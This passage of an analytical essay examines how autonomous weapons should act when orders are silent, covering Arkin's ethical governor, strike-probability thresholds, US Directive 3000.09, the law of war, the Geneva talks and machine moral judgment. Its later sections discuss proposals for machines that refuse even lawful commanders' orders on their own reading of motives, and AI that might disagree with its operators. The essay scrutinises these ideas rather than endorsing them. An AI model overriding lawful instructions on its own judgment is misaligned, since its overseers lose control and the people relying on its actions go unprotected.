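A weapon that fires in doubt because its commander declared "weapons free" is following the order, since the order covers cases of doubt. In Variant B, however, the commander set a limit on civilian harm that a strike would break, so striking would achieve the ordered result while ignoring one of the order's terms. We would say that a soldier who did this and cited the deadline had chosen which part of the order to obey.

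### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known formal design for restraint is the *ethical governor*. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose case for lawful robots Schieman discussed, described it in a technical report of 2007 and in later work. The governor is a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon's trigger. It contains prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking civilians, and obligations, which come from the mission's orders and rules of engagement. It releases force only on two conditions:

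$$\text{release force} \iff (\text{some obligation requires the attack}) \land (\text{no prohibition forbids it})$$

If no rule covers a situation, no obligation to attack applies, so the weapon holds fire. A robot ordered to attack tanks would leave a tractor alone even if nobody had written a rule about tractors.

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype and tested it in simulation. In one scenario, based on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, an unmanned aircraft finds a large group of enemy fighters in a cemetery. The mission would require an attack, but a prohibition on attacks near cultural property blocks it.

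The same logic settles variant B. The order requires the radar's destruction, but the limit on civilian harm forbids a strike while the civilians are there. The protocol did not rank the two. The governor always puts the limit first, however much depends on the radar, because a single prohibition is enough to block an attack.

Variant A shows that a weapon may still attack when its rules omit something important about the situation. The order to destroy radar vehicles is an obligation, and it covers this truck. If the list of prohibitions does not include surrender, nothing forbids the attack, and the governor allows it. The default of holding fire applies only when no obligation covers the target, so it does not protect people beside this truck.

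Arkin's outline of the procedure covers this case: if targets have surrendered or are wounded, the robot holds fire and alerts friendly forces to take them prisoner. The governor can therefore handle variant A as long as the system classifies the three figures with raised hands as having surrendered, so the difficulty is still perception.

No added rule would help in variant D. The prohibitions already ban attacks on civilian objects, but the governor applies that ban to the label it receives, which is "radar vehicle". A ban on attacking friendly troops would fail in variant C for a similar reason.

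Designers could get more restraint from the governor by writing the obligations more narrowly. For example, the order could oblige the weapon to attack only radars that are transmitting and have nobody standing outside. The weapon would then spare the crane and the surrendered crew, and probably the captured radar, since its new owners have little reason to transmit on the drive home. But it would also spare every enemy crew that switched its radar off to hide.

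### How sure the weapon has to be

Arkin's procedure also requires the robot to identify a target with enough certainty before it can attack. How much is enough depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that the target is right, *B* the benefit of striking a right target and *H* the harm of striking a wrong one. If holding fire counts as zero, an attack is worthwhile on average only if

$$p \cdot B > (1-p) \cdot H$$

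Moving every term with *p* to the left gives $p(H+B) > H$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters. Suppose killing a crane driver is nine times as bad as destroying a radar is good, so that *H* = 9*B*. Then *p* must be above 0.9.

Now suppose a ship's defensive gun detects a possible incoming missile. A correct shot would save the ship and its crew, while a wrong shot over open sea might destroy a friendly drone. If *B* = 4*H*, the bar is 1/5, or 0.2, so the gun should fire when the probability of a missile is above 0.2, even if the object is probably something else.

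Stopping is therefore not always the safe choice. If the ship's gun holds fire, the people it is supposed to protect can die. The effect is less direct in the radar hunt, but the aircrews also depend on the weapon. If it turns back from every doubtful truck, they remain exposed to any radar among those trucks.

A low threshold is right for the gun only where a mistake would do little harm, which depends on the ship's location. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, after the crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. With airliners overhead, *H* is far higher, so a threshold that suits the open ocean becomes reckless, and a weapon with a fixed threshold cannot adjust to the difference.

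The formula covers only doubt about the target's identity. In variant B the truck is certainly a radar, and the harm would come from hitting the people beside it. If we call that extra harm *S*, and assume it is the same whether or not the target is right, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{H+S}{H+B}$$

With *H* = 9*B* and *S* at half of *B*, the bar rises to 0.95. If *S* is as large as *B*, the bar reaches 1, and even certainty about the truck cannot justify the strike. This calculation puts lives and military gains on one scale, which many people would reject, and the law of war does not allow an attack merely because the result is positive. The calculation is still useful because people have to state how bad they think an error would be in order to use it.

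The threshold also leaves out the option of waiting, because it compares striking only with never striking. Suppose again that *H* = 9*B*, and that *p* is 0.95, above the threshold of 0.9. Striking now is worth 0.95*B* − 0.05 × 9*B*, or 0.5*B*. If the weapon could circle and settle the truck's identity from another angle, with a 30 per cent chance that a real radar would escape in the meantime, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 0.7*B*, or about 0.67*B*. Waiting is therefore better, even though *p* is already high enough to permit a strike.

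### Why the estimate is worst at a gap

The weapon has only its classifier's score, which can be far from the true value of *p*. In the invented example with the twenty cranes, the classifier gave a crane a score of 98 per cent, but only 33 per cent of all detections in the area were correct. If *p* is 0.98, the formula gives an average benefit of about 0.8*B* per strike, which clearly favours an attack, but if *p* is 0.33, it gives an average net harm of about 5.7*B*, which clearly rules one out.

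Engineers can calibrate a classifier by correcting its scores to match its record in tests. If objects with a score of 98 per cent turn out to be radars only 80 per cent of the time, the weapon can use 80 instead. But the correction is valid only for conditions like those in the tests, and a situation that the protocols do not cover is very often one that the testers left out too. The weapon's estimates are therefore least reliable in the situations where it has no instruction to follow and must rely on them most.

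In the formula, *p* should be the chance that the commander would want this object destroyed, which nobody estimated. The score of 98 per cent is the chance that the truck is a radar, and it is reasonable in variant C, where the truck really is one. The figure for *H* is also wrong, because whoever set it was thinking about a crane driver and not about the commander's own soldiers.

Raising the threshold for doubtful cases does not help at an unrecognised gap, because the weapon cannot identify the case as doubtful. Raising it for every case would prevent some attacks on cranes but make the weapon miss more radars. The crew would probably achieve more by choosing a smaller area and a shorter time, so that the weapon meets fewer things that the tests did not include. The number of weapons also matters, because each loitering weapon can make only one mistake, but a hundred with the same classifier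 could all make the same mistake about the same type of crane.

### What US policy requires

US policy allows only two of the five defaults when a weapon cannot stay within its limits. The original Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, required weapons to complete an attack within a time frame that matched what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that could not do so had to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input" before continuing. The January 2023 version adds geographic, operational and environmental limits, and a weapon that cannot stay within the limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input".

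Changing "seek" to "obtain" may have been only editorial, but it matters for a weapon without a communications link. Under the older wording, somebody could argue that a weapon had sought input if it sent a request and received no reply. Under the newer wording it must receive the input, so a jammed weapon has to end the attack. The newer sentence also drops the word "human", but the input still could not come from another machine. Human Rights Watch (2023), which noticed the same deletion in the definition of an autonomous weapon, pointed out that the directive defines an operator as a person.

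Under this requirement, the weapon in variant B should break off the engagement if the limit on civilian harm counts as one of the operational limits. The requirement does not help in variants C and D, where the strikes fall within the right time and area and the weapon has no signal that would make it stop. The text is also vague about what a weapon does after it ends an engagement. The weapon might fly home or turn to the next truck.

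The 2012 version had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. If communications failed, these weapons were to be limited to targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a weapon designed to begin choosing its own targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, and would normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

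The directive exempts some defensive weapons from that approval. They must be supervised, target objects rather than people, and protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Holding fire is likely to be most dangerous in these situations. For other weapons, reviewers must check before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Such a correction protects people from later weapons of the same type, but it comes too late for one already in the air.

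It is hard to tell which defaults US weapons have. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive or which weapons have gone through its reviews.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for AI systems to be both robust and controllable. As the memorandum defines them, these two goals could conflict when no instruction fits. *Robustness* includes maintaining performance outside the conditions a system was intended for, while *controllability* means that people can monitor and correct the system.

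A weapon that carries on in a situation nobody planned for could look more robust than one that aborts, unless the Pentagon counts a well-timed abort as good performance. If a weapon has no communications link, nobody can monitor or correct it in flight, so people can control it only through the limits they load before launch.

In a June letter, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against US troops, which is the danger in variant C. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the previous update, was less concerned. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the current text could adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he also wanted Congress to write human judgment over the use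 of force into law. NOTUS reports that a Senate defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

Proposals also differed on scope. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions, while CSIS wanted them to cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. Under the CSIS proposal, the rule about ending an attack would apply both to a dozen drones and to the program at headquarters that assigns them trucks as targets.

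The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials aim to have a new command for unmanned forces working by October 2027. The milestones she lists include career fields for robotics and the choice of a commander, but no new rules on when a weapon must stop. The department may have revised the directive without announcing it. Until it publishes a new text, outsiders cannot know whether the directive will keep the choice between ending the attack and obtaining an answer.

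The Pentagon has already changed a related document in this way. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 (republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*) that officials had approved a revised doctrine in April, without disclosing it, on how US forces choose targets in general. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

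A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply and the chapter may both be accurate, because the reply is about current systems and the chapter is about future ones. An official also told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop, but the directive permits autonomous weapons, so this is true only if launching the weapon counts as being in the loop. The targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools they use.

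## What the law of war requires when an order is silent or unlawful

The law of war binds the people who launch an autonomous weapon, whether or not anyone has programmed its rules into the weapon. The law can therefore be clear in a situation that the weapon's protocol does not cover.

### Cases the protocol omits and cases the law omits

The protocol in variant A does not mention surrender, but Article 41 of Additional Protocol I covers it. The article forbids attacks on anyone who is out of the fight, including a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, stops all hostile acts and does not try to escape. The ban applies if the attacker recognises the surrender, or should recognise it in the circumstances. The radar's crew meets these conditions, so nobody may attack them, whatever the weapon's instructions.

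A lawyer defending the strike could reply that the weapon attacks the truck, not the crew. The radar remains a military objective after the crew has climbed out, and the treaty's proportionality rule counts only harm to civilians. The ICRC rejected this reasoning for wounded and sick soldiers in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, arguing that attackers must count them in the expected harm because they deserve at least as much consideration as civilians. The same argument seems to apply to soldiers who have surrendered, although not every military lawyer accepts it. An attacker who can see the crew can usually avoid the problem by waiting until they have walked away from the truck.

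The law also covers variant B, because proportionality protects civilians who shelter beside a target, but the legal answer may differ from the protocol's. If the commander set a stricter limit than the law requires, a strike could exceed the limit and still be lawful. A fixed limit could also allow an unlawful strike. For example, if the radar had broken down and the enemy could not repair it, destroying it would bring so little advantage that even a small expected loss of civilian life might be excessive.

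The law also protects civilian objects such as the crane in variant D, but variant C is closer to a gap in the law of war. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so its rules on attacks probably do not protect the commander's own troops in the captured truck. The commander has every reason to prevent such a strike, but the law of war barely covers friendly fire. States mostly deal with it through their own military law and discipline, as the United States did in its inquiries into the Patriot shootings.

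### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires precautions during an attack as well as in planning it. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who arrives over a barracks and sees that it is now a school must break off the attack, even if the planners had good reason to approve the target.

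Unlike the rule for planners, Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must call off the attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary applies it mainly to the people carrying out the attack, since they are the most likely to see that something is wrong. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law puts the duty on each party to the conflict, which must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The customary rule matters for the United States because it has not joined Additional Protocol I.

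If nobody is watching the weapon, it is unclear to whom anything could "become apparent". On the narrowest reading, the duty arises only when a person learns the relevant fact. The launch crew cannot see the civilians in variant B, so it would have no duty to call off the strike. But an armed force could then reduce its duties by seeing less, for example by buying weapons without a video link. That fits badly with another part of Article 57, which requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations.

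We could instead treat a fact as apparent once the weapon's sensors have registered it. In variant B, the software has estimated that the civilian harm would exceed the limit. The attacking side has this information in a form its equipment can act on, and it would be strange if that side could ignore it because no human had read it. This reading makes no difference in variants A, C and D, where the sensors register an ordinary radar.

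On a third reading, a fact becomes apparent when someone on the attacking side learns it and can pass it on. In variant D, a reconnaissance aircraft might photograph the crane, and an analyst might recognise it. The analyst's headquarters would then have to stop the attack if it could, but it can't while the enemy is jamming the area.

How much this excuses depends on the meaning of "feasible", which Additional Protocol I does not define. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) traces the usual definition to a treaty on mines. Under that definition, "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". British, German, Australian and Canadian documents use nearly identical words. An earlier American version mentioned the success of military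 operations and left out humanitarian considerations, though Grimal and Pollard think the differences may be only in wording.

Recalling a jammed weapon is not feasible under any of these definitions. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and that does not make artillery unlawful. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two of someone deciding to fire, while the weapon in the radar hunt searches for two hours, during which far more can change.

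The people who choose the weapon know this before they launch it, and Article 57 also requires them to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods. They might use a weapon that they can recall, shorten the two hours, or program the weapon to hold fire when its sensors detect civilians. Holding fire in variant B would suspend the attack, as Article 57(2)(b) requires, even though people had programmed that response before launch.

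Grimal and Pollard go further and argue that the law will sometimes require commanders to use machines that can check a target again before striking. If such a machine is available and would cause less civilian harm, choosing a cruder weapon could breach the duty to take precautions. They accept an exception for a commander who has only a few of these machines and needs them elsewhere. They also doubt that using one would reduce the commander's duties, because war is too unpredictable.

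### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause is the law of war's general rule for cases that its treaties do not cover. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, and they did not want occupiers to take the treaty's silence as permission to do as they liked. The clause therefore provided that international law would still protect people in cases outside the treaty. Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I contains a modern version, which names three sources of protection: established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

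*Heed the Call* (2018), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It argues that the principles of humanity require compassion and respect for human life and dignity, which a machine cannot have. As evidence of public conscience, it cites opposition from members of the public, scientists, religious leaders and governments. It concludes that these weapons violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and that states should ban them.

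The military lawyer Michael Schmitt rejected this kind of argument in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons. He described the clause as a safeguard for gaps in the law and saw little gap here. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, including new ones. The clause would not make a weapon illegal if people could use it in keeping with those rules.

A similar dispute arose over nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom told the International Court of Justice that the clause could not make a weapon illegal by itself, and that anyone claiming a ban would have to identify a rule of customary law. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the court called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not find that international law banned nuclear weapons in all circumstances.

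Schmitt seems right that the clause does not create a ban. Public conscience is hard to measure, and governments that disagree about whether to prohibit a weapon are unlikely to accept that the clause already prohibits it. But the clause can still be used to rebut the argument that anything no treaty forbids must be allowed. If lawyers reviewing a protocol find no rule on how a weapon should treat someone whose gesture might mean surrender, the clause gives them a reason to interpret the existing rules in favour of protecting that person.

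This resembles what Lieber called construction, since the lawyers use the purpose of existing rules to decide a case those rules do not mention. Someone has to do the interpreting. A programmer could not load "the principles of humanity" into a target profile, so the clause can affect the weapon only through people who apply it before launch.

### A soldier's duty to refuse

So far the order has been lawful but incomplete. Now suppose that before the weapon takes off, a scout reports that a radar crew has surrendered, and the commander orders the launch crew to kill them anyway. This order covers the situation, but it is unlawful.

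The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, limits the common defence of following orders. Under Article 33, an order excuses someone who committed a crime only if they had a legal obligation to obey, they did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not *manifestly* unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The launch crew would have no excuse here, since every soldier should know that killing people who have surrendered is a crime.

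Article 33 governs whether a court can convict someone afterwards, but it does not directly require soldiers to disobey. The ICRC's study of customary law does state that every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

Countries differ on when soldiers may refuse an order. According to Grimal and Pollard, American soldiers may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful. German orders must also respect human dignity and serve an official purpose. Under Germany's Soldiers Act, ignoring an order that violates human dignity is not disobedience, and soldiers must not obey an order that would involve them in a crime. A German soldier can therefore refuse a degrading order even if it isn't criminal, whereas an American who did the same would face a greater risk of punishment.

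Australian law covers a situation closer to that of a weapon out of contact. Walker-Munro explains in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that Australian soldiers can presume an order is lawful if it shows no clear sign of illegality and comes from a superior acting within their professional role. If the order is ambiguous, they must ask for clarification. If they cannot get it, they must follow the law of war, and refuse the order if it clearly involves illegal conduct despite its ambiguity. In effect, a soldier who loses radio contact has a default action and may not simply choose the most aggressive reading of the order.

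A massacre in 1956 shows how differently people can respond to the same order. Israeli border police were enforcing a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border. Their commanders had brought the curfew forward at short notice, and labourers working outside the villages did not know. The major in charge told his officers to shoot anyone who was out after the curfew began. When one officer asked about the returning labourers, the major made clear there would be no exceptions. Police at Kafr Qasim killed nearly fifty people. At other villages, most officers who had received the same instructions let the labourers go home.

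An Israeli military court convicted eight of the men in 1958. The judge compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying above it. The standard is meant to cover only extreme cases, because an army could hardly function if soldiers had to investigate the legality of every instruction. It is less useful when only a lawyer or an intelligence officer would notice what makes an order unlawful.

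The original order in the radar hunt is not manifestly unlawful, because the commander may lawfully order the destruction of enemy radars and the facts that make a strike wrong emerge only after launch. A soldier at the scene in variant A would need to refuse only if the commander heard about the surrender and still insisted on the strike.

The launch crew cannot respond to what the weapon finds, so its last chance to refuse is when it activates the weapon. The crew might have grounds to refuse if, for example, the commander wanted to send a weapon that cannot detect surrender to an area where hundreds of enemy soldiers were surrendering. The crew would need to know both facts. Walker-Munro argues that soldiers working with autonomous systems must be able to check what those systems report against other evidence, such as ground or satellite surveillance. He warns that a system that has been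 reliable in the past may still be wrong the next time.

### Grimal and Pollard's refusing machines

Grimal and Pollard propose building part of the duty to refuse into the machine. They use the term *embodied artificial intelligence* for a system that can refuse an order to use force, and distinguish it from an autonomous weapon that selects its own targets once activated. The refusing system might be a missile, an unarmed reconnaissance robot or software at a headquarters.

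Grimal and Pollard suggest giving autonomous weapons "robot rules of engagement", a test with several stages. The machine keeps checking whether the target is the right one, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, and whether the order results from a human failing, such as a desire for revenge or self-preservation. It should reject an order when human error is evident, even if the order complies with the law of war. A separate system makes each check, so no one program has to make them all. Grimal and Pollard apply the test to several nuclear launch scenarios, which they regard as the most extreme setting for a refusal.

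One of their simpler examples is a ballistic missile that reassesses its target just before impact. If it detects a hospital next to the target, it can withdraw or destroy itself. They compare this with soldiers who arrive at a target, see that the situation is plainly different from what the planners imagined, and call off the attack. The missile would do much the same as the radar-hunting weapon in variant B if its designers had programmed it to put the limit on civilian harm first.

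The check on motives is much more ambitious, and harder to defend. The weapon in the radar hunt would have no evidence that the commander was acting out of revenge, because launch crews don't load that kind of information. A system at headquarters might have some, for example from recorded conversations. But a lawful order does not become unlawful because the person giving it is angry. A machine that rejected such an order would hold the commander to a higher standard than the law does, and if it misread the commander's tone of voice, it could leave the aircraft in the radar hunt unprotected. Grimal and Pollard recognise that their extra checks would raise the standard, and they see this as a possible advantage.

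They compare refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose if a pilot makes a dangerous mistake. But they also note in a footnote that airlines had to ground Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019 because of a faulty anti-stall system, which weakens the comparison. A missile that wrongly refused to attack would usually be less dangerous than a system that wrongly forced an airliner's nose down, but it would still endanger anyone relying on the attack.

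Like Arkin's ethical governor, the test depends on what the machine can detect. It would catch an order to strike beside a hospital if the hospital were on the machine's map, but it would not catch the crane in variant D.

### Whether a programmed refusal is disobedience

Grimal and Pollard note an objection, raised by the legal scholar Tetyana Krupiy among others, that disobeying an unlawful order requires agency and nuanced reasoning, so a machine without them cannot do it. Grimal and Pollard expect future machines to make decisions well enough to count, at first sight, as conscious. That is a large assumption, and their example does not depend on it, because the missile they describe can turn away from a hospital without being conscious.

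The missile is easier to describe as obeying an earlier order. A government decided that its missiles should not hit hospitals, and engineers programmed a check to prevent it. When a commander orders a strike beside a hospital, the missile has two instructions from different people, and its design gives priority to the older one.

Soldiers can be in this position too. If a sergeant orders a private to fire on a hospital and the private follows the army's standing order not to, the private both disobeys the sergeant and obeys the army. But the private has to decide which order to follow, perhaps while the sergeant threatens punishment, and could decide wrongly, whereas the missile's engineers have already made that choice.

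It also matters whether the commander can switch off the check. A commander who could have switched it off but left it on has accepted it as one of the limits of the order, so the missile follows the order, in the weaker, causal sense, when it turns away. If the commander cannot switch it off, the check works like a speed limiter that keeps a truck at 90 kilometres an hour even when the driver presses the accelerator. The truck is not disobeying the driver, because it is built to do less than the driver wants.

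A more capable machine might not fit this description. Suppose nobody had ranked the commander's orders against other instructions, and the machine concluded from general legal principles that it should not carry out a particular order. It would be less obvious whose earlier order it was obeying. Even then, this would count as refusal in the full sense only if the machine acted for a reason, which the weapon in the radar hunt does not do.

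Which description is correct makes no difference to the patients in the hospital, but it affects how well refusal works as a safeguard. To commit a massacre with soldiers, a government needs many people to cooperate, and each of them may refuse. In the villages neighbouring Kafr Qasim, most of the officers did not carry out the killing. If the government used autonomous weapons instead, it could remove the check from all of them with a single software update. The engineers might refuse to write that update, but there are fewer of them and they are further from the victims. Programmed checks can therefore add to the human duty to refuse, but armed forces that relied on them instead would lose an important safeguard.

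### The negotiations in Geneva

Existing law leaves open how much human judgment an attack with an autonomous weapon requires, and states have been discussing this under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The experts' report of 4 September 2026 contains both the working characterization of autonomous weapons and a set of elements for a possible agreement. The group's chair summarised these elements in remarks recorded in a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They require control and human judgment to ensure that states comply with the law, and they require that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect from it in different circumstances.

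Earlier drafts were stricter. A November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) provided that states "shall refrain" from acquiring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, except for the minimum number needed for training and countermeasures. Presenting late changes to the text, the chair said he had removed one much-disputed paragraph and mentioned objections to the word "shall", according to a United Nations transcript.

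IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by artificial intelligence. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the report to serve as the basis for a treaty.

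States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. Turkey said in a statement in the United Nations record that the references to control and human judgment neither create a new legal standard nor require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide on its form. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

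Before the review conference met in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

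The positions of some other military powers are harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. But it also describes European and NATO states in general, which include the first four of these, as willing to support a new treaty. According to the summary, diplomats accused Russia of stalling but thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise.

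Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both countries. At around two in the morning on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

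Under the final mandate, a group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A news report quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that a binding agreement is still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest.

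A binding version of the September elements might not change the radar hunt much. The commander could argue that people exercised judgment when they chose the area, the profile and the time limit, and that they understood what the weapon would do to any truck with a tall mast. Turkey's reading of the text would support this argument. The deleted requirement might have made more difference. If a person had to review each target before the weapon struck, the crew could not lawfully use it where it had no radio link, and someone would have had a chance to notice the raised hands, the civilians or the crane.

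## Whether a new situation takes judgment, and whether a machine can have it

The law protects soldiers who surrender, but no rule lists every gesture that counts as surrendering. Someone who saw the radar crew in variant A raise their hands would have to decide whether that counted. *Judgment* means deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it. A weapon with judgment might cope with gaps in its protocol, though it is less clear that it would then be following orders.

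### Obeying or judging

A weapon seems unable to follow an order in a situation the order does not cover. If it can only obey, it has no instruction to obey. If it handles the situation anyway, it has worked out for itself what to do, which looks like judging instead of obeying.

*Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) comes close to this dilemma by distinguishing an autonomous weapon from an AI that has autonomy. An autonomous weapon may act on many layers of learned behaviour without supervision, but it is still bound by its programming and carries out its operators' will. An AI with autonomy could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them. Bellaby thinks such an AI is well beyond what developers are aiming for and would be too unpredictable to use as a weapon.

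Even when an order does not cover a situation, the weapon's protocol almost always produces some result, as it does when the weapon strikes in variants A, C and D. The claim that an obedient weapon has nothing to obey therefore needs correcting on this point.

### The soldier who leaves the captured radar alone

The other half of the dilemma is false for people, who can use judgment and still follow an order. Under mission command, a soldier who leaves a radar alone because friendly troops have captured it does both.

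Suppose another soldier decides that the war is unjust and so spares every radar. This takes judgment too, but nobody would call it obedience. Judgment competes with obedience when it is about *whether* to carry out an order, but not when it is about *how* to carry it out. The dilemma treats all judgment as the first kind. Bellaby's worry about an AI that might disagree is also mainly about whether it would carry out its orders.

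The two kinds can be hard to separate in practice. If the commander in variant B had set no limit on civilian harm, a soldier who let the deadline pass to spare the civilians might be applying the commander's values, the law or their own conscience, and might not know which.

MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from sending a soldier who is more or less obedient or morally discerning. In both cases we rely on a deputy whom we do not directly control. The comparison suggests that a weapon could escape the dilemma as a soldier does, but it holds only for a machine that has judgment. The soldier escapes by understanding what the commander was trying to achieve and seeing that this case is different, and a weapon that compares outlines can do neither.

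### Whether moral judgment can be written down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, give the best-known philosophical case that machines cannot have moral judgment. They wanted objections that better engineering could never remove, unlike complaints about poor sensors. A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), sets out their first argument in three steps:

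1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment can be codified, meaning reduced to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment cannot be codified.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

For the second step, Purves and colleagues draw on several moral philosophers. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully we wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment depends on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles often say that people need judgment to apply them.

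Trying to write a rule for variant A shows the difficulty. "Hold fire if the crew raise their hands" would spare a crew reaching up to fix the mast, but not a crew who have thrown down their weapons and are lying on the ground. We could add both cases to the rule, but then we would have to say how a crew lying down to surrender differs from one taking cover. People handle these cases without a finished list, and it is hard to believe that they are unconsciously consulting one.

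The first step is weaker. Purves and colleagues support it with the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that computers rely on explicit instructions, which could never capture the unspoken knowledge behind human decisions. Philosophical Disquisitions replied at the time that a programmer does not have to write down any moral principles, because a machine could learn its own from many sample cases, or engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain. The point about learning has become much more important since 2015, because developers now build the most capable AI models mainly by training them on examples.

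Even if a trained model is still a program, and the numbers inside it are a kind of code, that does not rule out moral judgment. A brain is a finite mechanism too, and if no finite mechanism could produce moral judgment, people could not have it either. Purves and colleagues therefore need to say what brains have that computers must lack. They mention consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, but they do not choose between these. Computers may well be incapable of consciousness, but the point about written rules does not settle that, or the separate question of whether moral judgment requires consciousness.

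A version of the argument for trained systems would be roughly that a system has moral judgment only if it responds to what matters morally in situations unlike those in its training. Kripke's puzzle applies here too, since a system that always spared surrendering soldiers in tests may have learned to spare people who stand still. We would therefore have little reason to trust its judgment in a situation its protocols do not cover.

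This seems right, but it is a weaker conclusion than Purves and colleagues wanted, because it does not show that machines cannot have moral judgment. Harder tests, or better ways to examine what a model has learned, could reduce the problem. The same doubt arises about people, since an officer cannot test a soldier in every situation either. But the officer can at least assume that the soldier learned words like "surrender" in much the same way the officer did.

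### What the moral answers of AI models show

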